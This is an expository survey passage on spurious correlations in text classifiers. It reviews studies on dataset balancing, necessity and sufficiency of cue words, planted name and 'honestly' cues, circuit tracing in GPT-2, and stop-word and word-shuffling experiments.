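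Fine-tuned encoders learn such correlations, at least in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gardner and colleagues gave a model single words in place of sentence pairs. For each class, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to that class in the training data with the 50 words with the weakest. On SNLI, a large dataset, the model gave the class a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly linked words than for the weakly linked ones. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

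### Balancing single words is not enough

Someone who accepts the argument might try to build a dataset in which no word predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show with four training examples why this would not force a model to learn the language:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
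| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the condition exactly. A model can still get every example right by memorising the pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess the label of "good" on its own.

If the correlation between "amazing" and a positive label is spurious because context can reverse it, then so are the correlations for "very good" and for longer phrases. Removing the correlations for every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, would leave a classifier nothing to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove the harmful correlations and keep the useful ones.

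They also doubt that anyone should want a perfectly balanced dataset. Writers leave much of the context unstated, so readers need default assumptions. Someone who hears only that a friend received a present will assume the friend was pleased, although presents sometimes disappoint. A model trained on data in which presents please people exactly half the time could not make that assumption. Treating "amazing" as probable praise until the context suggests otherwise seems to be a similar default.

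Part of the disagreement is about what "spurious" means. Schwartz and Stanovsky find that some researchers use it for correlations that exist for no apparent reason, while others use it for correlations that don't hold in other texts. The link between "amazing" and praise is not spurious in the first sense, because the word's meaning explains it, but it may be spurious in the second, because it can fail in sarcastic texts.

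### Predicting a label and affecting it

A word can help predict a label without affecting it. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses this distinction to reply to Gardner and colleagues. A word is informative if the label's probabilities depend on whether the word is present. The label is invariant to the word if replacing the word does not change the label.

The reply uses a toy model of sentences like "The pizza was delicious". Each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The subject is either pizza or sushi, and the sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. A number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 describes the diners' tastes:

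$$P(\text{pizza},+) = P(\text{sushi},-) = \frac{1+\alpha}{4}, \qquad P(\text{pizza},-) = P(\text{sushi},+) = \frac{1-\alpha}{4}$$

A sentence about pizza is then positive with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$, which is 80% if $\alpha$ is 0.6. The word "pizza" helps predict the label, but replacing it with another food doesn't change the label, since "The sushi was delicious" is just as positive. In a city where people prefer sushi, $\alpha$ would be negative, and a classifier that had learned to rely on "pizza" would make more mistakes.

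The correlation between "amazing" and the positive label does not seem spurious. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" in a pizza review reverses the opinion. The correlation would also survive a change in diners' tastes, because it is hard to imagine any group of reviewers using "amazing" as plain criticism.

The toy model also shows how much it would take to make every word uninformative. Let $\beta_+$ be the share of positive sentences without negation, such as "was delicious". The remaining positive sentences negate an unfavourable adjective, as in "wasn't disappointing". Let $\beta_-$ be the share of negative sentences without negation, such as "was disappointing", while the rest are like "wasn't delicious". If there are as many positive sentences as negative ones,

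$$P(+ \mid \text{favourable adjective}) = \frac{\beta_+}{\beta_+ + 1 - \beta_-}, \qquad P(+ \mid \text{negation}) = \frac{1-\beta_+}{2-\beta_+-\beta_-}$$

| Positive sentences without negation | Negative sentences without negation | Positive, given a favourable adjective | Positive, given a negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

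Only the last row meets the condition for a competency problem. For real reviews to meet it, half of all satisfied customers would have to write something like "wasn't disappointing", and half of all dissatisfied ones something like "wasn't delicious". Ordinary reviewers don't write like this, and that isn't a bias in any reasonable sense. Eisenstein therefore objects that Gardner and colleagues blame the correlations too narrowly on human bias.

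Even in the last row, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment of the sentence, so a word can be uninformative in the dataset and still determine the label. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that are informative about the label even though changing them wouldn't change it. Statistics alone can't identify these words, because one also has to know something about the task, for example that the names in a cast list don't make a review favourable.

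The toy model assumes that the text determines the label, which fits datasets labelled by readers. In IMDb, Yelp and Amazon reviews, the reviewer chooses the star rating, and editing the text afterwards doesn't change it. Taken literally, the test would count every word in these reviews as spurious. For those datasets it makes more sense to ask whether a reader would infer a different rating from the edited review. Eisenstein acknowledges that researchers dispute the direction of causation and leaves the reverse case to later work.

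### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Negation is a problem for any simple division into good and bad cues. "Not" doesn't express an opinion, but nobody can judge "The film was not good" without it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such words with two probabilities. For a word $x$ and a label $y$, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

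$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{\text{without } x} \neq y \mid x \text{ present},\, Y = y)$$

$$\text{PS} = P(Y_{\text{with } x} = y \mid x \text{ absent},\, Y \neq y)$$

$Y$ is the true label of the text as it stands, and $Y_{\text{without } x}$ and $Y_{\text{with } x}$ are the labels it would have without and with the word $x$. Removing a word means replacing it with another that fits in its place.

The negative sentence "The film was not good" becomes positive if "very" or "surprisingly" replaces "not". If the label changes for eight out of ten such sentences, the probability of necessity (PN) of "not" for the negative label is 0.8. To estimate the probability of sufficiency (PS), we put "not" into positive sentences that lack it. "The film was really good" becomes negative as "The film was not good", but "The film was never boring" stays positive as "The film was not boring". If four out of ten sentences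 become negative, PS is 0.4. With these values, "not" is largely necessary for the negative label but far from sufficient.

Both probabilities are close to zero for the name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant". Another director's name would leave the sentence positive, and adding Spielberg's name to a complaint would not make it positive. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant and want a model to ignore them. A model must use "not", however, and goes wrong only if it neglects the words "not" combines with. It may neglect them because "not" occurred mostly in negative training texts, or because it never learned how constructions such as double negation work.

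Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - \text{PS}$. Almost every word is then spurious to some degree, because context can modify almost any word. They admit this definition may be too strict, and in practice they would accept words with a high PS as genuine. Their view of which words are spurious is therefore close to that of Gardner and colleagues, but they disagree about how a good model should treat those words.

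Irrelevant words and words that affect meaning, such as "not", require different tests. To test whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant word, one can replace the word and check that the prediction stays the same. Replacing "not" often should change the prediction, so the test has to keep "not" and vary the rest of the text. But the new text may be difficult for other reasons. In natural language inference, Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on pairs in which one sentence shares most of its words with the other but doesn't follow from it. The model labelled 93.6% of such pairs correctly in an ordinary test set, but only 56.2% in a test set written to expose reliance on shared words. The second set also required knowledge of constructions that are rare in the training data, so the drop in accuracy overstates how much the model relied on shared words.

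The two probabilities work less well for long reviews. If someone replaces "amazing" in a favourable 200-word review, the other 199 words still express the opinion. If someone inserts "amazing" into a long complaint, the review is still a complaint. Both probabilities would be low, and "amazing" would count as irrelevant, like "Spielberg". The definitions clearly separate the two words only in short texts, where one word may express the whole opinion.

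### How much a cue should count

A classifier can also give too much weight to a cue that deserves some. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, argue that a feature's influence on the prediction should equal its true effect on the label, meaning the average change in the label when someone adds the feature and changes nothing else. That effect is zero for "pizza" but not for many other cues.

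Film reviewers often include a rating, such as "8/10", in the text of a review. When the rest of the review is ambiguous, this rating is the best evidence of what the reviewer thought, though researchers have often treated it as spurious. An "8/10" can mislead when the rest of the review is plainly negative.

Bansal and Sharma took IMDb reviews with a rating in the text, replaced ratings of 7, 8 or 9 with a marker word and deleted ratings of 2, 3 or 4. The marker alone predicted the label with 90% accuracy. They then trained BERT on the reviews with and without the marker.

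| Reviews | BERT's accuracy with the marker | BERT's accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| positive, high rating in the text | 99.9% | 76.7% |
| negative, low rating in the text | 98.5% | 82.0% |
| negative, high rating in the text | 5.8% | 79.4% |
| positive, low rating in the text | 20.8% | 69.3% |
| all | 89.0% | 78.7% |

When the rating and the label disagreed, BERT nearly always followed the rating. Its overall accuracy was no better than using the rating alone, so it had gained almost nothing from the hundreds of other words. BERT clearly relied too heavily on the rating, but the rating is still a useful cue. It usually agrees with the label, so removing it altogether lowered accuracy by ten percentage points.

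The right weight for the marker is harder to determine. Adding the marker raised BERT's predicted probability of a positive label by 72 percentage points. A statistical correction for other words that tend to accompany high ratings reduced this estimate to 53 points, and another method gave 45. Nobody knows the true effect for these reviews, which makes the principle hard to apply.

### Asking people which words are genuine

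If identifying spurious cues requires knowledge of the task, one can ask people who have it. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call a correlation between a word and a label genuine if, other things being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in choosing the label. They trained one word-counting classifier on sentences from film reviews and another on sentences from Kindle book reviews, and listed the words with the largest weights. Two annotators then judged whether the correlations of words from these lists were genuine or spurious.

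| Sentences from | Genuine words | Spurious words |
|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 174 | 90 |
| Kindle reviews | 100 | 119 |

Annotators judged about a third of the film words and more than half of the Kindle words to be spurious, although all of them strongly influenced the classifier. They labeled "enjoyable" and "boring" as genuine, and "animated" and "Spielberg" as spurious. Across these datasets and two collections of toxic comments, the annotators agreed on about 96% of the words, and most of their disagreements came from slang and abbreviations. People therefore seem to share a fairly clear idea of which words should matter, even if researchers can't agree on a definition of "spurious".

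Wang and Culotta also tried to predict these judgments from the data. For each sentence containing a word, their program looked for a sentence with a different word in a similar context and compared the labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence, and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", came from a negative one. This suggests "refreshing" matters. "Under the direction of Spielberg" and "under the direction of Kevin" both came from positive sentences, which suggests the name doesn't matter.

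A second classifier used such comparisons to separate spurious words from genuine ones. Given one word of each type, it would rank them correctly 78% of the time for film reviews and 66% for Kindle reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are well below the annotators' agreement with each other, which supports Eisenstein's view that statistics must be combined with human knowledge.

They then removed the spurious words from the original classifiers. On sentences where those words pointed to the wrong label, the score for separating positive from negative sentences rose by up to 20 points for films and 30 for Kindle books. On sentences where they pointed to the right label, it fell by about 20 points. Those sentences were more common, so overall performance gradually declined, which shows that spurious words can make a classifier more accurate on ordinary text.

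Human judgment has limits too, because the annotators put each word in one category, but the same word can play different roles. In Wang and Culotta's example, "joke" is favourable in a description of a funny man and unfavourable in "This movie is a joke". "Not" fits neither category well, since it can determine the label only together with other words.

### Editing opinion words out of reviews

These definitions concern which words a classifier should use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested which words BERT does use. They gave GPT-4o unlabeled training texts and asked it for surface patterns that recur but are not essential to the task. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a short piece of code, such as a check for "amazing", "astonishing" or "astonished". The researchers then used statistical tests on 5,000 texts per dataset to select ten patterns that correlated strongly with a label.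 Of the IMDb reviews that matched the "amazing" pattern, 83% were positive.

GPT-4o then edited texts to remove the pattern without changing the sentiment, and a different language model checked the label. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as exploited if removing it caused a statistically significant average drop of more than 3 percentage points in BERT's probability for the associated label.

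| | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns strongly correlated with a label | 10 | 10 |
| Average odds ratio (odds of the label with the pattern, divided by the odds without it) | 4.94 | 5.14 |
| Patterns common enough to test | 5 | 8 |
| Average change in probability after editing | −0.26 points | −0.67 points |
| Patterns exploited | 0 | 0 |

The procedure can detect when a model relies on a pattern. In natural language inference, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, and removing one typically lowered the probability by 7 to 15 points.

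Ravuru and Srivastava give two conflicting interpretations of the sentiment result. In the main text they call it expected, because opinion words are how a text expresses its label. In an appendix they say models "have learned to ignore" the correlations. The experiment doesn't support the second interpretation, because an edited text had to express the same opinion and therefore needed other words that expressed it. The instructions ruled out simply substituting a synonym, but the rewritten sentence and the rest of the review could still contain different opinion words.

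Even a model that only adds up word weights could produce this result. Suppose a review contains ten favourable words with a weight of 0.5 each. The total is 5, which gives a 99.3% probability that the review is positive. Removing one of those words lowers the total to 4.5 and the probability to 98.9%, a drop of only 0.4 points.

The result for SST-2 is a little more informative because its sentences are short. BERT has less other text to base a prediction on, and an edit that removes "terrific" must usually express the praise another way. BERT's predictions hardly changed, which suggests that it recognises the same opinion in different words. When a text matched several patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them all at once, so the small effect isn't simply due to one listed word replacing another.

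But the evidence is thin. It comes from one model, trained once. In the inference experiments, RoBERTa did not rely on three of the nine patterns that BERT relied on, so results for one encoder may not apply to another. Ravuru and Srivastava don't report how many edited texts the sentiment test used. They had a person check 100 edits, but only from the inference and toxicity datasets.

The choice of patterns also limits the result. GPT-4o was told to look for patterns that don't matter to the task, but for sentiment it returned almost nothing but opinion words such as "excellent" and "worst". The experiment therefore didn't test any cue that most people would call spurious, such as "pizza" or "Spielberg", and BERT may still rely heavily on those.

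Other evidence suggests that opinion words matter a great deal. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with the eight IMDb patterns from BERT's internal representation, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They point out that the erasure removes much more than the listed words, so it can't show what any one word contributes. *Out of Order* (2020) examined single words more directly, using SST-2 sentences for which RoBERTa labelled all five randomly shuffled versions correctly. The researchers estimated which word in each sentence contributed most to the prediction, and a sentiment dictionary listed about 57% of these words as positive or negative. Sentences with a positive top word were always positive, and 94.4% of those with a negative top word were negative. The researchers calculate that one such word can predict the label of at least 60% of the SST-2 sentences they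 used for testing.

One opinion word can thus be enough for the right label even though, as in the editing experiment, no particular word is necessary. Testing whether BERT relies too much on "amazing" requires negative reviews that contain the word. Ravuru and Srivastava used texts like these to screen the patterns before editing. They checked whether BERT wrongly predicted a pattern's associated label more often when the pattern was present, and it did for all eight IMDb patterns. The patterns may not have caused the additional mistakes, since a negative review that calls something amazing probably contains other praise as well and would be hard to classify even without the word.

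## Names, function words and other cues that express no opinion

Function words, such as "the", "of" and "they", hold a sentence together but describe little by themselves, and they occur in both favourable and unfavourable reviews. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) kept only the function words in several sentiment datasets, shuffled them within each text and trained BERT on the result. BERT still classified 77.3% of the Yelp reviews correctly.

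| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, function words only | Frequency score, function words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 97.6% | 77.3% | 70.4% |
| IMDb | 94.2% | 68.7% | 64.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 85.2% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| tweets (six emotions, grouped into positive and negative) | 98.4% | 57.8% | 58.2% |

Half the texts in each dataset are positive, so guessing would score 50%. The last column comes from a simple formula that needs no neural network. Let $P(w)$ be the share of all function words in positive training texts that are the word $w$, and let $Q(w)$ be the same share in negative texts. The score of a text with function words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

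$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P(w_i)}{Q(w_i)}$$

and the predicted label is positive if $f$ is above zero. Suppose "and" makes up 6% of the function words in positive texts and 5% in negative ones, while "not" makes up 1% and 1.5%. Each "and" then adds 0.18 to the score and each "not" subtracts 0.41. A text with one "not" and two "and"s comes out just below zero, and a third "and" makes it positive.

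### What the dataset contains and what the model uses

The 77.3% figure shows that function words in Yelp reviews carry information about the rating, which any model could learn. A model that sees whole reviews may gain little from that information, since words like "delicious" and "rude" are much better evidence.

Liusie and colleagues took the BERT model they had trained on complete IMDb reviews and tested it on only the shuffled function words of new reviews. It was 57.7% accurate, compared with 68.7% for the model trained on function words. The full-text model for Yelp was 56.6% accurate. The full-text models had therefore learned some of the correlation between function words and sentiment, but far less than the data contained.

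Even these figures are hard to interpret. A shuffled string of function words is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may respond to it erratically, and the figures may understate what it has learned. The model may also use function words only when it has no other cues, in which case they would hardly affect its prediction for a normal review.

Liusie and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only on the reviews, without pretraining. Given just the function words, it scored 60.0% on IMDb and 65.0% on Yelp, higher than BERT on both. On complete reviews it scored 88.2% and 93.0%, lower than BERT. Pretraining seems to make a classifier depend less on such cues, probably because a pretrained model already represents words like "tedious" well and needs fewer examples to learn what they indicate.

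In another test, they ranked complete tweets by the frequency score from IMDb, which is only weakly related to a tweet's sentiment. They then checked whether models trained on IMDb predicted "positive" for high-ranked tweets more often than the true labels warranted. The network without pretraining clearly did, but BERT did only slightly. This test is better evidence about ordinary use, and it suggests that function words have a small influence on a pretrained encoder.

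### Do "not" and "but" carry no meaning?

Liusie and colleagues assume that shuffled function words contain no meaningful information about sentiment, so any success with them must come from spurious correlations. This is doubtful because their word list includes "not", "no", "nor", "but", "only", "too", "very" and "against", as well as words like "the" and "of". The list comes from NLTK, a popular language-processing toolkit, and the tutorial *Stop words with NLTK* prints it in full.

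NLTK's stop word list was designed to remove words that supposedly carry little information about a document's content, not for sentiment analysis. *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) traces the history of several such lists. NLTK's descends from an older one by the Snowball project. Snowball's *An English stop word list* sorts pronouns and verb forms under grammatical headings but puts "not", "but", "too" and "very" in a group called "the rest", with the remark that classifying them is pointless. Most of the 52 lists that Nothman and colleagues compared include "not".

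Shuffling hides what "not" applies to, but the word's presence is still evidence. If reviewers negate words of praise more often than words of criticism, as in one of Eisenstein's examples, a negation suggests a negative review. "Too" is similar, since people write "too long" more often than "too good". A classifier that learns these correlations is indirectly using what the writer said, and some of the 77.3% must come from them.

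That explanation does not apply to other function words. A dissatisfied diner may be more likely to tell a story ("we waited", "they told her"), which would make "they" and "had" signs of a bad review even though neither word criticises anything. Longer reviews also contain more function words, and dissatisfied customers may write more. BERT could use length directly, which might be one reason it beats the frequency score by seven points on Yelp.

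Some programs split contractions such as "didn't" into "did" and "n't", and Nothman and colleagues found only one list that included "n't". Depending on how their program split words, Liusie and colleagues may therefore have deleted many of the negations. Repeating their experiment without "not", "but" and similar words, while keeping the number of words per text the same, could show how much of the accuracy comes from meaning. They didn't do this, so their accuracies are an upper limit on what the empty words alone contribute.

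### Actor names

An actor's name does not indicate whether a reviewer liked the film. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify the sentiment of short excerpts from IMDb reviews, after pairing actors' names with one label each. In the main setting, a name appeared in 72 of the 24,862 training excerpts. The model's accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points on test excerpts whose sentiment contradicted the label paired with the name.

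Those 72 excerpts are about 0.3% of the training data. (The study also gives the figure as 0.03%, which must be a slip.) Such a small share can have a large effect because the effect depends on how consistently a name appears with one label. If a name were unrelated to the label, the chance of it appearing 72 times with the same label would be practically zero. Training rewards a model for using any word, however rare, that predicts the label this consistently.

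Eshuijs and colleagues also varied how often the name appeared, from 0.1% to 0.3% to 1% of the excerpts (roughly 25, 72 and 250). The model relied on the name more when it appeared more often, and less when it sometimes appeared with the other label. Real names nearly always appear with both labels, since even a much-loved actor is in some bad films.

### How the model turns a name into a label

The same study traced how GPT-2 processes the name. GPT-2 updates each word's vector through a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a small network called an MLP, which processes the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 predicts the label from the vector at the last position, so the name can affect the label only if attention heads carry information from the name's position to the last one.

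The researchers found the following route:

1. The MLP in the first layer reads the vector for the name and adds what the model associates with it. After training, this includes the association with a label.
2. The vector keeps this information as it passes through the middle layers.
3. A few attention heads in the late layers attend to the name and convert the association into a push towards "positive" or "negative". Eshuijs and colleagues call them Label Heads.
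4. The model adds this push to the evidence from the rest of the text and predicts the label with the higher score.

The association forms at the name itself, so it doesn't depend on what the reviewer writes afterwards. Eshuijs and colleagues describe the result as a premature decision that bypasses the context.

They identified the route by path patching, which measures how much one connection inside a network matters. The researcher runs the model on two texts that differ only in the name, one planted and one neutral, and records the output of every component. The researcher then reruns one text, replacing the signal along a single connection with the recorded signal from the other text and keeping everything else as it was. If the prediction changes, that connection carries part of the effect.

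The same method can test a whole set of connections, or circuit. Let $d$ be the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative". The share of the name's effect that the circuit reproduces is

$$\frac{d_{\text{circuit}} - d_{\text{neutral}}}{d_{\text{name}} - d_{\text{neutral}}}$$

where $d_{\text{circuit}}$ is the value when only the circuit receives the signals from the planted name. If $d$ is 1 with the neutral name, 5 with the planted name and 3.3 with the circuit alone, the share is 2.3/4, or about 57%. Eshuijs and colleagues report shares of 57% and 69%. The circuit thus explains more than half of the effect, but a good part of it must travel by other routes.

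Disabling the Label Heads reduced the fall in accuracy by four fifths, from about 30 points to 6, which is more than one might expect from these shares. One reason could be that accuracy depends only on which score is higher. If the name's effect on the scores shrinks by two thirds, what remains is often too weak to outweigh the rest of the review.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much names matter in practice. A real name rarely appears with only one label, and a full-length review contains far more evidence to outweigh a misleading name than a short excerpt does. GPT-2 is also small and old, and a newer model might not store or use the association in the same way. But 0.3% of reviews is a plausible frequency for a name, and a dataset about films contains many names.

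### Neutral words that end up among opinion words

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, studied a related change in RoBERTa. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every review with the word "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative. They fed single words to the model before and after fine-tuning and listed the words whose vectors were closest to those of "book" and "movie".

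| Word | Neighbours before fine-tuning | Neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, baffled |
| book | store, library, material | perfect, remarkable, benefited |

To measure the drift, Chew and colleagues took the 100 nearest neighbours of a word before fine-tuning and the 100 nearest afterwards. A second model, trained on unfiltered reviews, rated how positive each neighbour was, and the researchers averaged the differences:

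$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|g(a_i) - g(b_i)\right|$$

Here $g$ is the second model's probability of "positive", and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are neighbours before and after fine-tuning. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film" was initially one of the closest neighbours of "movie", but the drift did not spread to it, and it scored 0.03 in both cases.

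Chew and colleagues conclude that "movie" loses its meaning during fine-tuning. That may be too strong, because they used vectors from the last layer, which serves to separate positive from negative texts. If the model predicts "negative" for the one-word text "movie", its vector should lie near those of other words with the same prediction. The earlier layers may still represent "movie" as similar to "film". Similarly, GPT-2 added an actor name's association with a label to whatever else it represented about the name.

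Fine-tuning causes the drift, and limiting how much the model can change during fine-tuning largely prevents it. When Chew and colleagues penalized the squared change in each of the model's parameters, the score for "movie" fell from 67.4 to 4.83. Penalizing changes to the word vectors lowered it to 2.28.

### Planted cues in larger models

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* that larger models can also learn planted cues. They inserted "honestly" into Yelp reviews with a probability that rose by 25 percentage points per star, from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews. In a second version, they began each review with "I wrote this review in" and the name of a city or country, using countries more often as the rating rose. They fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models to predict the number of stars, then tested each model once with the same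 pattern and once with the pattern reversed.

The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the five ratings. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the reviews with a given rating and is usually right when it predicts that rating.

| Model | "Honestly", same pattern | "Honestly", reversed | Place name, same pattern | Place name, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.625 | 0.314 | 0.652 | 0.318 |
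| Llama 2 7B | 0.514 | 0.472 | 0.459 | 0.416 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.723 | 0.161 | 0.431 | 0.362 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.456 | 0.689 | 0.671 |

None of the place names in the test appeared in the fine-tuning data. BERT's score still halved, so it must have learned to associate country names as a group with high ratings. Removing a list of known names from the training data might therefore not stop a model from using other names of the same kind.

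The differences in accuracy between the two tests overstate the harm, because part of each difference comes from "honestly" raising accuracy on the first test. A rule that ignored the rest of the text and predicted five stars whenever "honestly" was present and one star otherwise would be right 40% of the time with the original pattern, twice the rate of random guessing, and never with the reversed one.

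Llama 2 13B has by far the largest gap for "honestly". Zhou and colleagues found the much smaller gap of Llama 2 7B statistically significant but not this one, presumably because the 13B model's results varied a great deal between training runs. In most of the other comparisons, the Llama models lost less than BERT. Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust. Their figures support this but can't show that size makes the problem worse.

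Weakening the pattern reduced its influence. When Zhou and colleagues cut all the insertion rates by a fifth, the average contribution of "honestly" to BERT's five-star score fell from 1.58 to 0.53. The mix of ratings among reviews with "honestly" stayed the same, but the word no longer appeared in every five-star review, so its absence no longer ruled out that rating.

### Cues that nobody planted

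Researchers plant cues in texts so that they know which cues they should find, but this cannot show how often such cues occur naturally. Eshuijs and colleagues also found cues in ordinary reviews, including "4/10" and "Tarantino". A rating like "4/10" is usually a useful cue, but "Tarantino" is a director's name and expresses no opinion.

Stronger evidence comes from a related task, detecting toxic online comments. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose editing test found no reliance on particular opinion words in sentiment classification, applied the same test to this task. Six of the ten patterns they found were words for groups of people, such as religions. These words often occur in insulting comments, although they are not insults themselves. BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten patterns, at least when the edits removed several at once. BERT was 92.6% accurate overall but only 59.0% accurate for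 the worst combination of group and label.

Prompted language models have not been fine-tuned on a sentiment dataset, but they have read a great deal about well-known people. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences from news articles. They asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the politician. The researchers had chosen sentences that remained sensible with any of the names, so the answer should not have depended on the name. They measured inconsistency as

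$$\frac{1}{450}\sum_{i=1}^{450} H(Y_i)$$

where $H(Y_i)$ is the entropy of the labels that sentence $i$ received with the different names. It is zero if every name gets the same label.

Every model was inconsistent in every language. The models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left and centre and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. Noise could explain some of the inconsistency, since changing any word can change the label of a borderline sentence, but it would not favour one political side. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the larger versions of Llama 3 and Qwen also showed this political pattern more strongly than the smaller ones, plausibly because they have learned more about each politician. Replacing the real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency and in most cases slightly improved accuracy.

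These models date from 2024. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna with the names of 995 famous people. The models had to extract facts, such as a person's occupation, from a short text. When the text contradicted what a model had learned about the famous person, none of the three ever answered from memory. When the text did not mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation 17 percentage points more often if the text used that person's name than if it used an invented one, despite instructions to use only the text.

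The study did not test sentiment, but in one part the models rated applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10. When a profile mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised the average rating only slightly, by 0.22 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Wang and Song eliminated the factual errors by replacing names with a placeholder or by adding a sentence saying that the person in the text was not the famous one.

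If sentiment works the same way, a current model should not call a scathing review positive because it mentions a popular director, though GPT-2 might. The name could still sway a current model when the text states little or no opinion. "The new Tarantino is nearly three hours long" could be a complaint or a recommendation, and a classifier that must answer "positive" or "negative" has little evidence except the director's name and the film's length.

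## Texts whose words and meaning point in opposite directions

A classifier that tracks meaning keeps its label when only the wording changes, and changes its label when the opinion changes, even if nearly all the words stay the same. Rewording tests check only the first of these. A program that labels every text "positive" passes them all with a flip rate of zero, although it ignores the text entirely and mislabels every negative one.

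La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, object that most research on robustness looked only at the first half. They propose also testing linguistic rules, such as negating the opinion. A classifier is robust to a rule if its performance drops by at most a small amount $\tau$ when the texts are changed. They score guessing as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1. On a balanced dataset, the program that always answers "positive" scores 0 both before and after the change, so it passes this test too, and the definition is useful only for a classifier that is already accurate.

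### Measuring sensitivity to meaning

A minimal edit is a small change of wording that reverses the sentiment of a text. If $e(x_i)$ is a minimal edit of text $x_i$, a classifier's sensitivity to meaning over $n$ texts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq f(e(x_i))\big]$$

This is the flip rate formula, with edits in place of rewordings. A good classifier scores close to 0 on rewordings and close to 1 on minimal edits. High sensitivity doesn't show that the labels are right, because a classifier that gets both versions wrong also changes its label. Researchers therefore often report consistency, the share of pairs for which both labels are right.

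The table shows several versions of one sentence. The word counter gives "good" a weight of 2, "bad" −2, "not" −0.5 and every other word 0. It adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability of "positive".

| Change | Text | Sum | Word counter | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | The food was good. | 2 | positive (0.88) | positive |
| negation | The food was not good. | 1.5 | positive (0.82) | negative |
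| shifter | The food was hardly good. | 2 | positive (0.88) | negative |
| contrast | The food was good, but the service was bad. | 0 | undecided (0.50) | leans negative |
| contrast, reversed | The service was bad, but the food was good. | 0 | undecided (0.50) | leans positive |
| comparison | Airline food is good compared with this. | 2 | positive (0.88) | negative |
| irony | The food was so good that the dog refused it. | 2 | positive (0.88) | negative |

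A shifter is a word that weakens or reverses an opinion without being a plain negation.

Different weights would correct some rows but not all. With a weight of −3 for "not", the counter gets "not good" right, but it then gives "not bad" a sum of −5. In fact no weights work. Let $g$, $b$ and $n$ be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not", and let $c$ be a constant that the counter adds to every text. "Good" and "not bad" should be positive, while "bad" and "not good" should be negative:

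$$c+g>0,\quad c+n+b>0,\quad c+b<0,\quad c+n+g<0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $2c+g+b+n>0$, and adding the last two gives $2c+g+b+n<0$, which is a contradiction.

A model that also counts pairs of neighbouring words avoids this problem, as does VADER, which has rules for negation and "but". Neither would help with the last two rows, which readers understand because they know that airline food has a poor reputation and that dogs eat almost anything.

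### Shuffling the words

Fine-tuned encoders can use word order, and shuffling the words of a sentence tests whether they do. *Out of Order* ran this test on SST-2 sentences that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact variant of BERT) had labelled correctly, half of them positive. With the words in random order, an average of 84.0% of the labels stayed correct, where guessing would give 50%. With blocks of three words shuffled instead, 90.6% stayed correct. The models' average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.96 when single words were shuffled.

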